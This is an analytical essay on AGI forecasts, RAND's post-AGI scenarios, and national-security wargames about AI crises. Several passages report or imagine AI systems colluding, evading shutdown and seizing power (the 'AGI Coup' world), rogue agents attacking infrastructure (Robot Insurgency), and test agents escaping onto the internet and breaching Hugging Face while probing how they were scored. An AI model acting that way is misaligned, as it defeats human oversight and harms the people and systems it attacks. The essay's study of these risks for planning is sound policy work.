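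The 2027 and 2050 dates differ partly because the two groups define AGI differently, and AI could take over AI research well before it could do most other professional work cheaply. But AI that could automate all white-collar work would come close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and might meet it if it were cheap enough. The two groups also disagree about when that kind of AI will arrive. The institute surveyed its panel six months before the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's mind.

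### METR's measurements and their limits

That evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system completes in 50% of attempts. In September 2025 participants at the Capitol roundtable read that the best systems had a time horizon of just over two hours on software tasks, and that this figure was doubling every seven months. By May 2026 METR was reporting at least 16 hours for the best model it had tested and warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The AI Futures Project sees a more basic problem in that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

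In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of Anthropic based on internal data and staff interviews. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures. Anthropic combines the results of many tests into a single score, and its models had been gaining about 15 points a year. Since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year, which METR estimates as 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

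This is the best evidence so far that AI is accelerating AI research, but it has several weaknesses. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not account for the change, but the public version of the report omits the evidence. METR describes the 80 percent as a very uncertain guess.

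The case for acceleration also depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. METR's next post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered public models and reported that their capabilities were becoming harder to measure. This is a problem for the federation's plan to watch for thresholds, because the thresholds are becoming harder to detect as they get closer.

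AI may perform quite differently on real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than the charts based on METR's measurements imply. He finds that between June and October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than those charts predict. He attributes the gap to the tests, which favor tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the only company in METR's investigation, so both could be right about the companies they studied. He also measures task length, while METR's figure of 1.9 concerns how fast test scores rise.

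So far, forecasters' track records favor the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, but a limited one, because 18 months of progress is weak evidence of how long the last and hardest human tasks will take to automate.

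For planners, how fast these forecasts change may matter more than the dates. Lifland's median moved by about three years in one quarter. A government that needed four years to build a program, and was waiting for forecasters to agree before starting, would have learned in November 2026 that it might already be too late. But a government that plans only for 2027 could be just as wrong in the other direction. Zvi makes both points, arguing that a good plan has to work whether or not the crucial events happen next year.

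### If AI spreads slowly

The main objection to this planning comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to steam power or electricity. In the Federation of American Scientists' summary of this view, AI may improve a great deal, but over a longer period, and society will take even longer to absorb it. Factory owners, for example, needed decades to rearrange their plants around electric motors. Some proponents also expect diminishing returns from making AI systems larger.

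Progress in 2026 has weakened the claim that AI will improve slowly more than it has weakened the claim that people will adopt it slowly. Naam's data suggest that a system can do very well on tests and still struggle with ordinary work. If that gap lasts, a government has more time than the test scores suggest, and should spend more of it on training, regulation and helping companies use AI than on preparing for a sudden crisis.

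This has some support inside CNAS. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary carried on CNAS's site, praised the White House for leaving AGI out of its AI Action Plan. It describes AGI as an arbitrary term that matters to industry insiders, and argues that policy should focus on deployment and adoption.

*Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence*, a CNAS commentary published in The Dispatch in December 2025, calls for humility but warns that uncertainty "does not absolve policymakers" from taking precautions. It also treats humility as a reason to avoid drastic action, noting that the mere idea of a permanent advantage has already led to calls for a Manhattan Project and for military strikes to stop anyone from building AGI.

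The planners reply that they do not need to win the argument about speed. Chorev and Predd say that national security leaders have to be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. They could add that slow adoption protects a country from only some of RAND's five problems. Systemic shifts in power require whole armies and economies to change, which takes time, but a cyberattack needs only one capable user, and an AI system that escapes its operators needs none.

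That reply does not cover every measure planners might want. Oliver Stephenson, who wrote background papers for the roundtable, warned participants that some measures could be essential if AGI is imminent and counterproductive if AI develops gradually. Restricting access to advanced models may be one such measure, since it also slows adoption.

Stephenson adds that a grand national project could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the trillion-dollar disaster in the earlier example were otherwise certain, a $200 billion project bought purely as insurance would have to prevent a fifth of the loss to break even.

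## Sets of possible worlds after AGI

A government that cannot predict when AGI will arrive can still describe several ways it might turn out, and look for policies that would work in more than one of them. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight such worlds. The report is RAND's fullest account of what might follow AGI, and Barry Pavel directs RAND's National Security Research Division.

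### How RAND built its eight worlds

The method draws on assumption-based planning, which James Dewar and three RAND colleagues set out in 1993. Planners take an existing plan, list the assumptions it depends on, and ask which of them could fail. They then choose signposts, events that would show an assumption is starting to fail. The full version of assumption-based planning also includes actions that help keep an assumption true and hedges in case it fails. For example, an army that plans to reinforce an ally by sea assumes that the ally's ports will be open. A signpost might be a rival buying missiles that can reach those ports, and a hedge might be storing equipment in the ally's country beforehand.

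Pavel and colleagues had no plan to test, so they wrote short stories about the future and then listed what would have to be true for each one to happen. All the stories assume that AGI is possible and that it transforms the world. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, one of RAND's stricter definitions.

They first reviewed published work, including statements from industry and journalists because there was little academic research on the subject. From this they drafted a few scenarios, which they discussed in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The drafts sorted futures by whether humans succeeded in governing AGI. In two, they succeeded, through either a "New Renaissance" of controlled scientific progress or a halt to development. In the other three, they failed, and power went to AGI itself,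 to one country or alliance, or to armed groups and other nonstate actors.

The interviewees kept asking instead how many actors would be able to build AGI, and this became the first axis of the final set. High costs and export controls on chips tend to limit the number, while cheap training, open publication and theft tend to increase it. Pavel and colleagues chose this axis partly because governments can influence it.

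The second axis has four outcomes: the United States gains power, its adversaries gain power, both lose power, or AGI development stops. The set has four because experts disliked treating AGI as something the United States would simply win or lose.

| Outcome | Several actors in a close race | One actor far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads: the United States and its allies adopt AGI fastest and keep chips from their rivals. | The New '90s: the United States controls the most advanced AGI and decides who can use it. |
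| US adversaries gain | Cold War 2: the United States and China build equivalent AGI and compete as rough equals. | Authoritarian Advantage: China uses AGI for surveillance, industry and influence abroad while unrest weakens the United States. |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier: AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and political radicals all get it. | The AGI Coup: AGI systems work together to take power from humans. |
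| Development stops | The Corked Bottle: after a serious accident, a treaty restricts AGI, but the United States and China both cheat. | Mushroom Cloud Computing: China fears falling permanently behind and turns to force, perhaps over Taiwan. |

### Four of the worlds in detail

Pavel and colleagues give assumptions for every world but very few signposts, so most of the warning signs below are inferences from those assumptions.

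In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. This makes wide access look dangerous, so the US government takes direct control of development, in close partnership with companies. Other countries build AGI more than a year after the United States and put it to use years later. They could fall behind because export controls work, because American laboratories prevent theft, or because nobody finds a way to build AGI with fewer chips. The United States gains most, and allies get whatever access Washington grants them.

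A growing gap between the best American and Chinese models would be a warning sign of this world, but it would also fit the Coalition of Democracies. The two worlds differ mainly in whether AI favors attackers, so watching whether defenders repair flaws as quickly as AI finds them would help tell which one is emerging.

In Cold War 2, AGI remains expensive, so only the United States and China are at the front. Each tries to deny the other chips and research, and both fail. The resulting tie counts as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States starts ahead and loses its lead. The two countries compete to make others dependent on their AGI, and autonomous weapons raise the risk of an accidental war around Taiwan or in the South China Sea. The clearest sign of this scenario would be Chinese developers repeatedly matching new American models despite export controls. To reduce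 the danger, Pavel and colleagues suggest Track Two diplomacy (talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments) and more openness about AGI development.

The Corked Bottle starts with an accident, such as an AI malfunction that damages critical infrastructure. The accident happens early enough for governments to agree on a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centers. But the United States and China both keep working on AGI in secret. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would do better if both complied, but each is tempted to cheat whatever the other does. Neither country gains an advantage, though both benefit from keeping AGI away from terrorists and criminals.

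The first sign of this world would be a major accident followed by serious negotiations over inspections. In Pavel and colleagues' account, each government looks for cheating on the treaty by watching the other for scientific breakthroughs and significant changes in economic growth or infrastructure. These are poor indicators, because AI that the treaty allows could cause all of them.

In the AGI Coup scenario, companies race to use AI in their own research, which produces superhuman systems that nobody has properly tested. Armed forces and businesses hand more decisions to these systems because cautious competitors fall behind. The systems cooperate with each other, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people cannot switch them off even after noticing that they misbehave. No country gains, including the one whose companies built the systems.

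Pavel and colleagues break this story into four assumptions: capable AI develops goals that conflict with human interests, human oversight and technical safeguards both fail, separate systems manage to collude, and together they can overthrow governments. If each assumption had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of a coup would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much the story depends on all four uncertain assumptions being true. The calculation leaves out another route that Pavel and colleagues describe, in which people gradually hand over authority for efficiency and the systems don't need to collude.

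AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, which is some evidence for the second assumption. Stronger warning signs would be separately built systems covering for one another, or a hospital network or military command that could no longer run without its AI. Another would be staff approving AI decisions without checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. It is more common when decisions are urgent or hard to verify.

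### A Canadian set that ends in 2030

In March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part in a similar one-day exercise in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) summarizes the exercise.

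Their set combines three uncertainties about AI in 2030. AI's abilities can follow any of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence. Humans either can or cannot control it reliably. The frontier has many developers, a few or only one. That makes 30 combinations, of which they kept five:

- AI Stall: AI barely improves after 2026, but its use spreads widely.
- Precarious Precipice: AI stops just short of AGI, and a single breakthrough could change that.
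- Hypercompetition: two or more companies or governments control rival superintelligences.
- Hyperpower: one company or government controls the only superintelligence.
- Rogue ASI: nobody controls the superintelligence.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. They also left out every future in which AI is at roughly human level in 2030, reasoning that this stage would be very short because a company with one human-level system could run many fast copies and soon reach superintelligence. If they are right, most of RAND's worlds describe a period too brief to plan for. But thousands of artificial researchers would have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips, so the period between AGI and superintelligence could last long enough to plan for.

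Three of the five scenarios rest on assumptions that Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider unrealistic. The two writers include the stall to mark the lower limit of what could happen. They think humans are unlikely to control a superintelligence, at least one that arrives soon, but they include two scenarios in which someone does because companies and policymakers are counting on such control. These are good reasons to discuss the scenarios, but they also mean that the five are not a sample of likely futures.

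Workshop participants named nuclear war as the main risk in the version of Hyperpower where the United States has the only superintelligence. They thought an adversary might start the war before the gap became too large. Pavel and colleagues classify a very similar world, the New '90s, as one where the United States gains, and they put war in a separate category. That separation makes little sense for Canada, which would suffer in such a war without having controlled the AI.

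Participants were much more afraid of Chinese control. They identified no benefits from it, and some said it would mean the end of the world. Their fear probably reflects Canada's alliances more than what China would do.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their recommendations into no-regret actions and "necessary bets", each of which matters mainly in one scenario. Planners would normally prepare the bets and wait before carrying them out, but they suggest that governments may need to start on both the no-regret actions and the bets now, since the cost is modest compared with the stakes. That advice is hard to accept for every bet. The bets for AI Stall include removing regulations to speed up adoption, while those for Precarious Precipice include international limits on how much of society to automate. A government can't follow both policies, though it can draft them. Another bet is to develop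 the ability to prevent anyone in the world from creating superintelligence, which would be one of the most ambitious arms control projects ever attempted.

### Sullivan and Feldman's questions, and Europe's missing plan

Sullivan and Feldman's essay, which appears in Kritik Bakis, also describes eight worlds, based on three questions with two possible answers each. The questions are whether AI will reach superintelligence or bring more gradual gains, whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing.

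These questions help identify what a policy argument takes for granted. Those who want to prioritize frontier research assume that breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy, while those who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Once both sides see this, they can debate the evidence on how quickly Chinese companies have matched past American models. RAND's worlds are harder to use this way, because nobody can observe which country AGI empowers until it happens.

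Sullivan and Feldman's set also separates out two possibilities that RAND's does not. One is that AI is useful but doesn't transform the world. The other is that China is not racing, which Stokes's report for CNAS suggests is the case. But none of the three questions is about whether humans can control the AI, so the set cannot distinguish the New '90s from the AGI Coup. Sullivan and Feldman also define the goal as preserving America's advantage in as many futures as possible, a goal that a reader in Ottawa or Brussels may not share.

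Europe has a small part in RAND's eight worlds, mostly as a partner in the Coalition of Democracies. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) focus on the continent in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, written for RAND's European arm. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. They find that Europe knows too little about progress at the frontier, competes poorly and has limited leverage over the supply of AI. EU and member-state strategies are fragmented and too small for what may be at stake.

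Under the proposal, the president of the European Commission would ask someone with high political standing and technical credibility to write an "AGI Preparedness Report", ideally within six months, and present it to the European Council, where national leaders meet. The report would cover how Europe can benefit from AGI and remain sovereign, how its institutions and societies can prepare for rapid change, and how it can strengthen international stability.

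The format resembles Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which got a lot of attention but left governments to decide how much of it to carry out. The study would also need its own set of possible worlds, because the answers depend on which one arrives. In the New '90s, Europe's access to AGI depends on Washington, and sovereignty might require expensive European data centers. In the Wild Frontier, access is easy and the money would be better spent on defenses. Daan Juijn and Bengüsu Özcan, who co-wrote the paper, had already helped write five scenarios for another think tank, the Centre for Future Generations.

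### What RAND's eight worlds leave out

Pavel and colleagues conclude that centralization is perhaps the most crucial factor in how AGI develops. Their interviewees often said something similar, but the scenarios don't support it. The table lists every outcome under both centralized and decentralized development, so knowing how many actors build AGI doesn't tell us who gains. That depends mostly on other assumptions, such as whether AI favors attackers, suits authoritarian governments or obeys its operators. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that the two axes affect each other, but the larger problem is that one axis is a cause and the other is a result, and they chose the results first.

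The table leaves out some futures. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and China both gain power over everyone else, but folded it into the first two because one side usually benefits more. The table also omits the New Renaissance, which appeared in the interview drafts and was the only world defined by what AGI does for people in general. No world in the table is one where AGI development clearly stops. The great powers cheat in the Corked Bottle, and Mushroom Cloud Computing describes why a war might start but does not cover what happens to AGI afterward.

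The way Pavel and colleagues draw policy lessons is a more serious weakness. They call investment in American leadership a foundation of several favorable scenarios, but a plan should also be tested in the unfavorable ones. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, America's growing lead frightens China into using force. Chip export controls likewise help the United States in the Coalition of Democracies and perhaps in the New '90s, but they fail in Cold War 2 and the Wild Frontier and help cause the conflict in Mushroom Cloud Computing. Someone could still reasonably support them, but only after judging some of these worlds more likely than others.

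The report gives no probabilities for that judgment. Pavel and colleagues say that they chose worlds for their impact, that some may be unlikely, and that the set is not exhaustive. They also warn that their assumptions may prove false and that, because they interviewed mainly AI experts, the scenarios may overemphasize technology and repeat the experts' blind spots.

The script used for every expert interview included a question about which draft scenario was most likely and why. The published appendix summarizes themes from the answers but does not give the number of experts who chose each scenario. Those counts would have given readers some guidance on likelihood, such as whether the experts thought a coup by AGI was about as likely as a second Cold War or far less likely, although 26 opinions about earlier drafts would not have been a forecast.

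## Exercises that rehearse an AGI crisis

Scenarios describe where AGI might lead, but they don't show how officials would behave in the week one began to unfold. RAND studies this with its Day After exercises, in which people play the president's senior advisers during a crisis over advanced AI. RAND used the same format in the 1990s to rehearse crises over nuclear proliferation and attacks on computer networks.

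### How an exercise runs

An exercise lasts two hours, and the players do not have to prepare. Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser who has called the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned office but does not have to imitate the person who holds it.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the procedure. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about the crisis. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action drawn up by their fictional staffs, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with more news, usually bad, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first recommendations. Some groups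 also work backward from the crisis to discuss what could have prevented it.

RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group's advice in the first turn does not change the second, and players who recommend sabotage never find out whether it would have worked.

A notetaker records the discussion. RAND analysts later compare the notes from every run of a scenario and sort them into key issues, capabilities and playbooks. Key issues are the judgments that the players' advice depended on, such as who launched an attack. Capabilities are things the players wished the government already had, and playbooks are plans they wished someone had already written. Notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies, so some items are RAND's inferences.

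The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Smith and colleagues chose the short interval because AI is improving so quickly. Unless the script specifies otherwise, players assume that politics, foreign relations and the weaknesses of computer networks are about the same as today. This keeps the briefing short and lets officials use what they know. It also favors the attacker, because AI improves sharply while defenses stay the same, although the same AI could presumably help defenders find and repair weaknesses. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players argued that the United States would need AI-enabled defenses of its own.

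Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. If each run lasted about two hours, that is 13 or 14 players per run.

### When players believe a lead will last

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. It opens with US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that represents AGI and asks the government for direct support.

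The players had to judge whether China's 12-month schedule was realistic and whether the company's threshold meant what the company claimed. They also debated what was holding American companies back. They often advocated investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they identified ways to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They wanted the government to get better at following AI development at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with the companies.

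Predd and colleagues' main finding is that players who believed in a first-mover advantage chose more aggressive responses. Players' beliefs about this advantage influenced how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but weaken crisis stability, the condition in which no side gains by striking first during a crisis. Some players worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity, and they wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

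This is probably the most useful result of the series, because it identifies a belief that the advice depends on. Two advisers could agree about China's intentions and the risk of war, yet recommend opposite policies because they disagreed about whether a lead would last. Players wanted the government to be able to settle that question quickly, but that would be hard because the answer depends partly on what rivals do afterward.

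The finding does not show that belief in a lasting lead caused the aggressive advice. People who already favored confronting China might have been more inclined to believe in such a lead. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that rivals would catch up within months and the other half that they would not, then comparing the recommendations. Each run would take only two hours.

The Two Moonshots script also has China racing to build AGI, with a budget and a deadline, though think tanks disagree about whether it is. A player who doubted, as Stokes does, that AGI guides Chinese policy would have had to drop that doubt or dispute the intelligence in the script.

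Players behaved similarly in Cyber Surprise, which RAND ran six times in 2025 and which involves a less speculative technology. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about RAND's report, players learn that China has built an AI system that automates software engineering, including repairing security flaws. American intelligence starts losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and others disrupt Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points toward Beijing but is not conclusive.

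Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested intelligence operations to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power.

The crisis in this exercise begins when China repairs its own networks. Although this was a clearly defensive step, it alarmed players because it removed an American advantage, and each day of waiting would leave them with fewer options. Such a crisis becomes unstable because caution can seem riskier than attacking.

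### Attacks with an unknown culprit

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. The scenario starts with a cyberattack on American vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

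In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move forces to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

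How sure the players need to be of China's guilt before mobilizing depends on how much damage each possible mistake would do. Suppose, as an invented example, that mobilizing against an innocent China would do three times as much damage as failing to mobilize against a guilty one, because it could start a war and would lose a partner needed to contain the agents. Mobilizing would then make sense only if the probability of Chinese guilt was above 75 percent. If the two mistakes would do equal damage, the threshold would be 50 percent. Better attribution helps by moving the probability well away from the threshold, even if the players never become certain.

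Players also looked for no-regret actions that did not depend on who was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks pushed them toward more aggressive and disruptive measures.

Players were much less sure how to carry out these measures. In every run, they questioned whether the government could shut down large numbers of connected machines, many of which belong to private companies or come from abroad. Some thought off switches would have to be physical, since an attacker might control the software. Players in two runs raised concerns about security and civil rights.

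Once the players knew that AI agents were responsible, all four groups wanted to attack them but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. These weapons damage electronics over a wide area, so they could have disabled some of the infrastructure the players were trying to save. In two runs, players debated whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves. Some thought the emergency might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

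By the second turn, all four groups considered cooperation with China vital. They wanted a back channel for discussing rogue AI to be in place before any crisis, and they wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. A government could prepare both, but the channel is more urgent if the players are right that diplomacy would be hard to set up in a week.

Attribution was also a problem in a scenario without rogue AI. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In them, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to separate protest from foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. They thought the campaign's messages were not especially convincing but succeeded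 because the audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. If so, identifying the culprit faster would help but would not remove that distrust.

### Pandemics, lost jobs and national champions

In the Viral Uplift scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI and starts a global pandemic, while several governments and nonstate groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts.

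Players disagreed about whether AI was a force multiplier, which makes existing biological threats worse, or a game changer. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. The two questions are related, because if AI mostly helps states and groups that already have weapons programs, intelligence agencies have a limited number of targets to watch. If it gives the same ability to almost anyone, the model may be easier to control than its users. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices found little evidence that models of that time did this, but the exercise began with a virus that AI had already helped to make.

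They also debated when a biological threat should trigger escalation, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. They ranked better biological surveillance and early warning highest among the capabilities they considered, which also included monitoring the spread of weapons and improving intelligence and counterintelligence. The top choice is easy to defend because early warning would also help against a natural pandemic, so it would be useful no matter who is right about AI.

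*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (2026), a third-party summary by ThinkTankWeekly, reports that the exercises indicated that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and that players consistently favored resilience, including more medical countermeasures.

Players in RAND's economic exercises raised job loss and the concentration of power at home, both of which RAND's five problems leave out. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* combines results from 26 games of the Economic Crisis and Business and Civil Society scenarios, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace workers much faster than retraining programs or unemployment systems could respond. They also warned that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. They repeatedly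 worried that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They found no good answer to competition with China, since adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and adopting it more slowly could mean losing ground abroad.

RAND's recommendations include emergency spending that lawmakers approve in advance and that starts automatically when job losses pass a threshold. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a related report, considers what people outside government could do. Drawing on five exercises, interviews and published work, it suggests that investors, insurers and large customers reward AI developers for managing risks well, and that employers and unions plan for workers to change jobs.

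The number of games behind these findings is hard to establish. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* also covers 26 games, some of them from Business and Civil Society, and its *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games from part of the same period. Some games probably appear in more than one report, so adding the totals would overstate the evidence.

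Three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France used the same method with a different kind of crisis. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded an AI developer. Criminals were using the developer's model for cyberattacks. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that acting against the company was politically difficult because it meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model independently, so they depended on the developer's account of its risks. Then a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost what influence it had.

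The European officials spent much of their time on the relationship between a government and its own AI company, while the American players in Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise spent much of theirs on China. Europeans and Americans may well have different priorities, but the scripts also gave them different problems.

### What the exercises can show

Only 17 of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials, according to the participant table in Smith and colleagues' report. The other 33 were analysts at RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. All 11 players in the fourth run were current or former officials, compared with six of the 39 in the other three runs.

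This matters little for some findings. Attribution was central both in the run with only officials and in the run where nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. But the script hid the culprit's identity, which almost any group would have wanted to know.

A more serious weakness is that the exercises had no control group. RAND could have given some groups the same scenario with human hackers behind the attack. If those groups had also asked for backup systems, secure communications and a plan for shutting down machines, we would learn from these requests what officials want in any large cyberattack, but very little about AGI. Much of the Robot Insurgency list looks as if it would apply to any large cyberattack. The clearest exceptions are the ability to analyze an AI model quickly, a way to fight one, and some understanding of its motives.

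The four runs also differed slightly, because Smith and colleagues adjusted the scenario and the courses of action as they went. The players discussed options that RAND had prepared, so an option may have come up often partly because RAND had suggested it.

The designers also scripted what the technology could do. They stipulated that AI agents could spread through the world's infrastructure in a week, so the players' discussion could not test whether that is possible. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how a loss of control would happen, and say they emphasized it because the potential harm is so large. Many players said an effective response might be nearly impossible, but they were judging a scenario that RAND had invented.

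RAND replies that the goal of the exercises is, in Girven's words, "not prediction but preparedness". They are meant to identify decisions, capabilities and plans that a government might need. Smith and colleagues add that US policy on AGI will probably develop through crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance.

Robot Insurgency can be useful even if its scenario is unlikely, just as a fire drill doesn't need a realistic estimate of the chance of fire. It can show officials that nobody in their government knows how to shut down a fleet of robots. But the likelihood of each crisis matters when RAND uses the results to set spending priorities. Girven also calls the runs a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, but that research claim needs comparisons that the exercises have lacked.

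Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency and may make some of those comparisons. They say that future players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. If groups with either advantage made noticeably different decisions, RAND would have much better evidence that the advantage was worth paying for.

Results from outside RAND offer some support. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising, an exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. It also concludes that AI races are destabilizing and that international cooperation is crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, although a game cannot show that real governments would race.

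### The scripts and the events of 2026

Robot Insurgency sets its attack in late 2025 or early 2026. In July 2026, real AI agents attacked an outside organization, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI was testing the agents' cyber abilities when they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

The attack took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out. Attribution therefore took about a week, as it does in RAND's script, but it came from the company running the agents, which was presumably best placed to check what they had done. The incident supports some players' suggestion that the government would need help from AI companies to analyze an attack. It is weaker evidence of how long attribution would take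 if the agents belonged to a criminal group or a hostile state, which would have no reason to come forward.

Outside confirmation came on August 26, more than five weeks after OpenAI's finding, when METR published its investigation and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. A real Principals Committee meeting in late July would have had to rely mostly on OpenAI's account, much as the European players relied on their fictional developer.

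The players in Robot Insurgency wanted to know whether an attack by AI was accidental or intentional. That question has no simple answer in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but the agents were pursuing a goal, which METR thought was mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. A playbook that gave officials only the categories "accident" and "attack" would have fitted the incident badly.

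China soon entered the discussion, even though the source was known to be American. *Red Kraken*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, paired OpenAI's disclosure with a speech Xi Jinping gave a day later about China's role in AI, and presented both as signs of a new age of cyber strategy. It may be reasonable to discuss them together, since China could use similar agents, but the July attack itself is evidence about how well an American company controlled its systems.

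The second turn of Two Moonshots also has a partial counterpart in real events. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, people disagreed about what its results meant on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores on the same day. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

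OpenAI said that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The technology site The Next Web responded with a headline attributing the score to the harness, not the model. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

An official comparing Astra with a Chinese model would want the lower score, because it comes from a harness that does not favor any company. The higher score is probably more useful for judging what Astra could do in practice, since real users can give a model extra tools. Even the lower score was far above the best model's score in March, which was about 0.5 percent.

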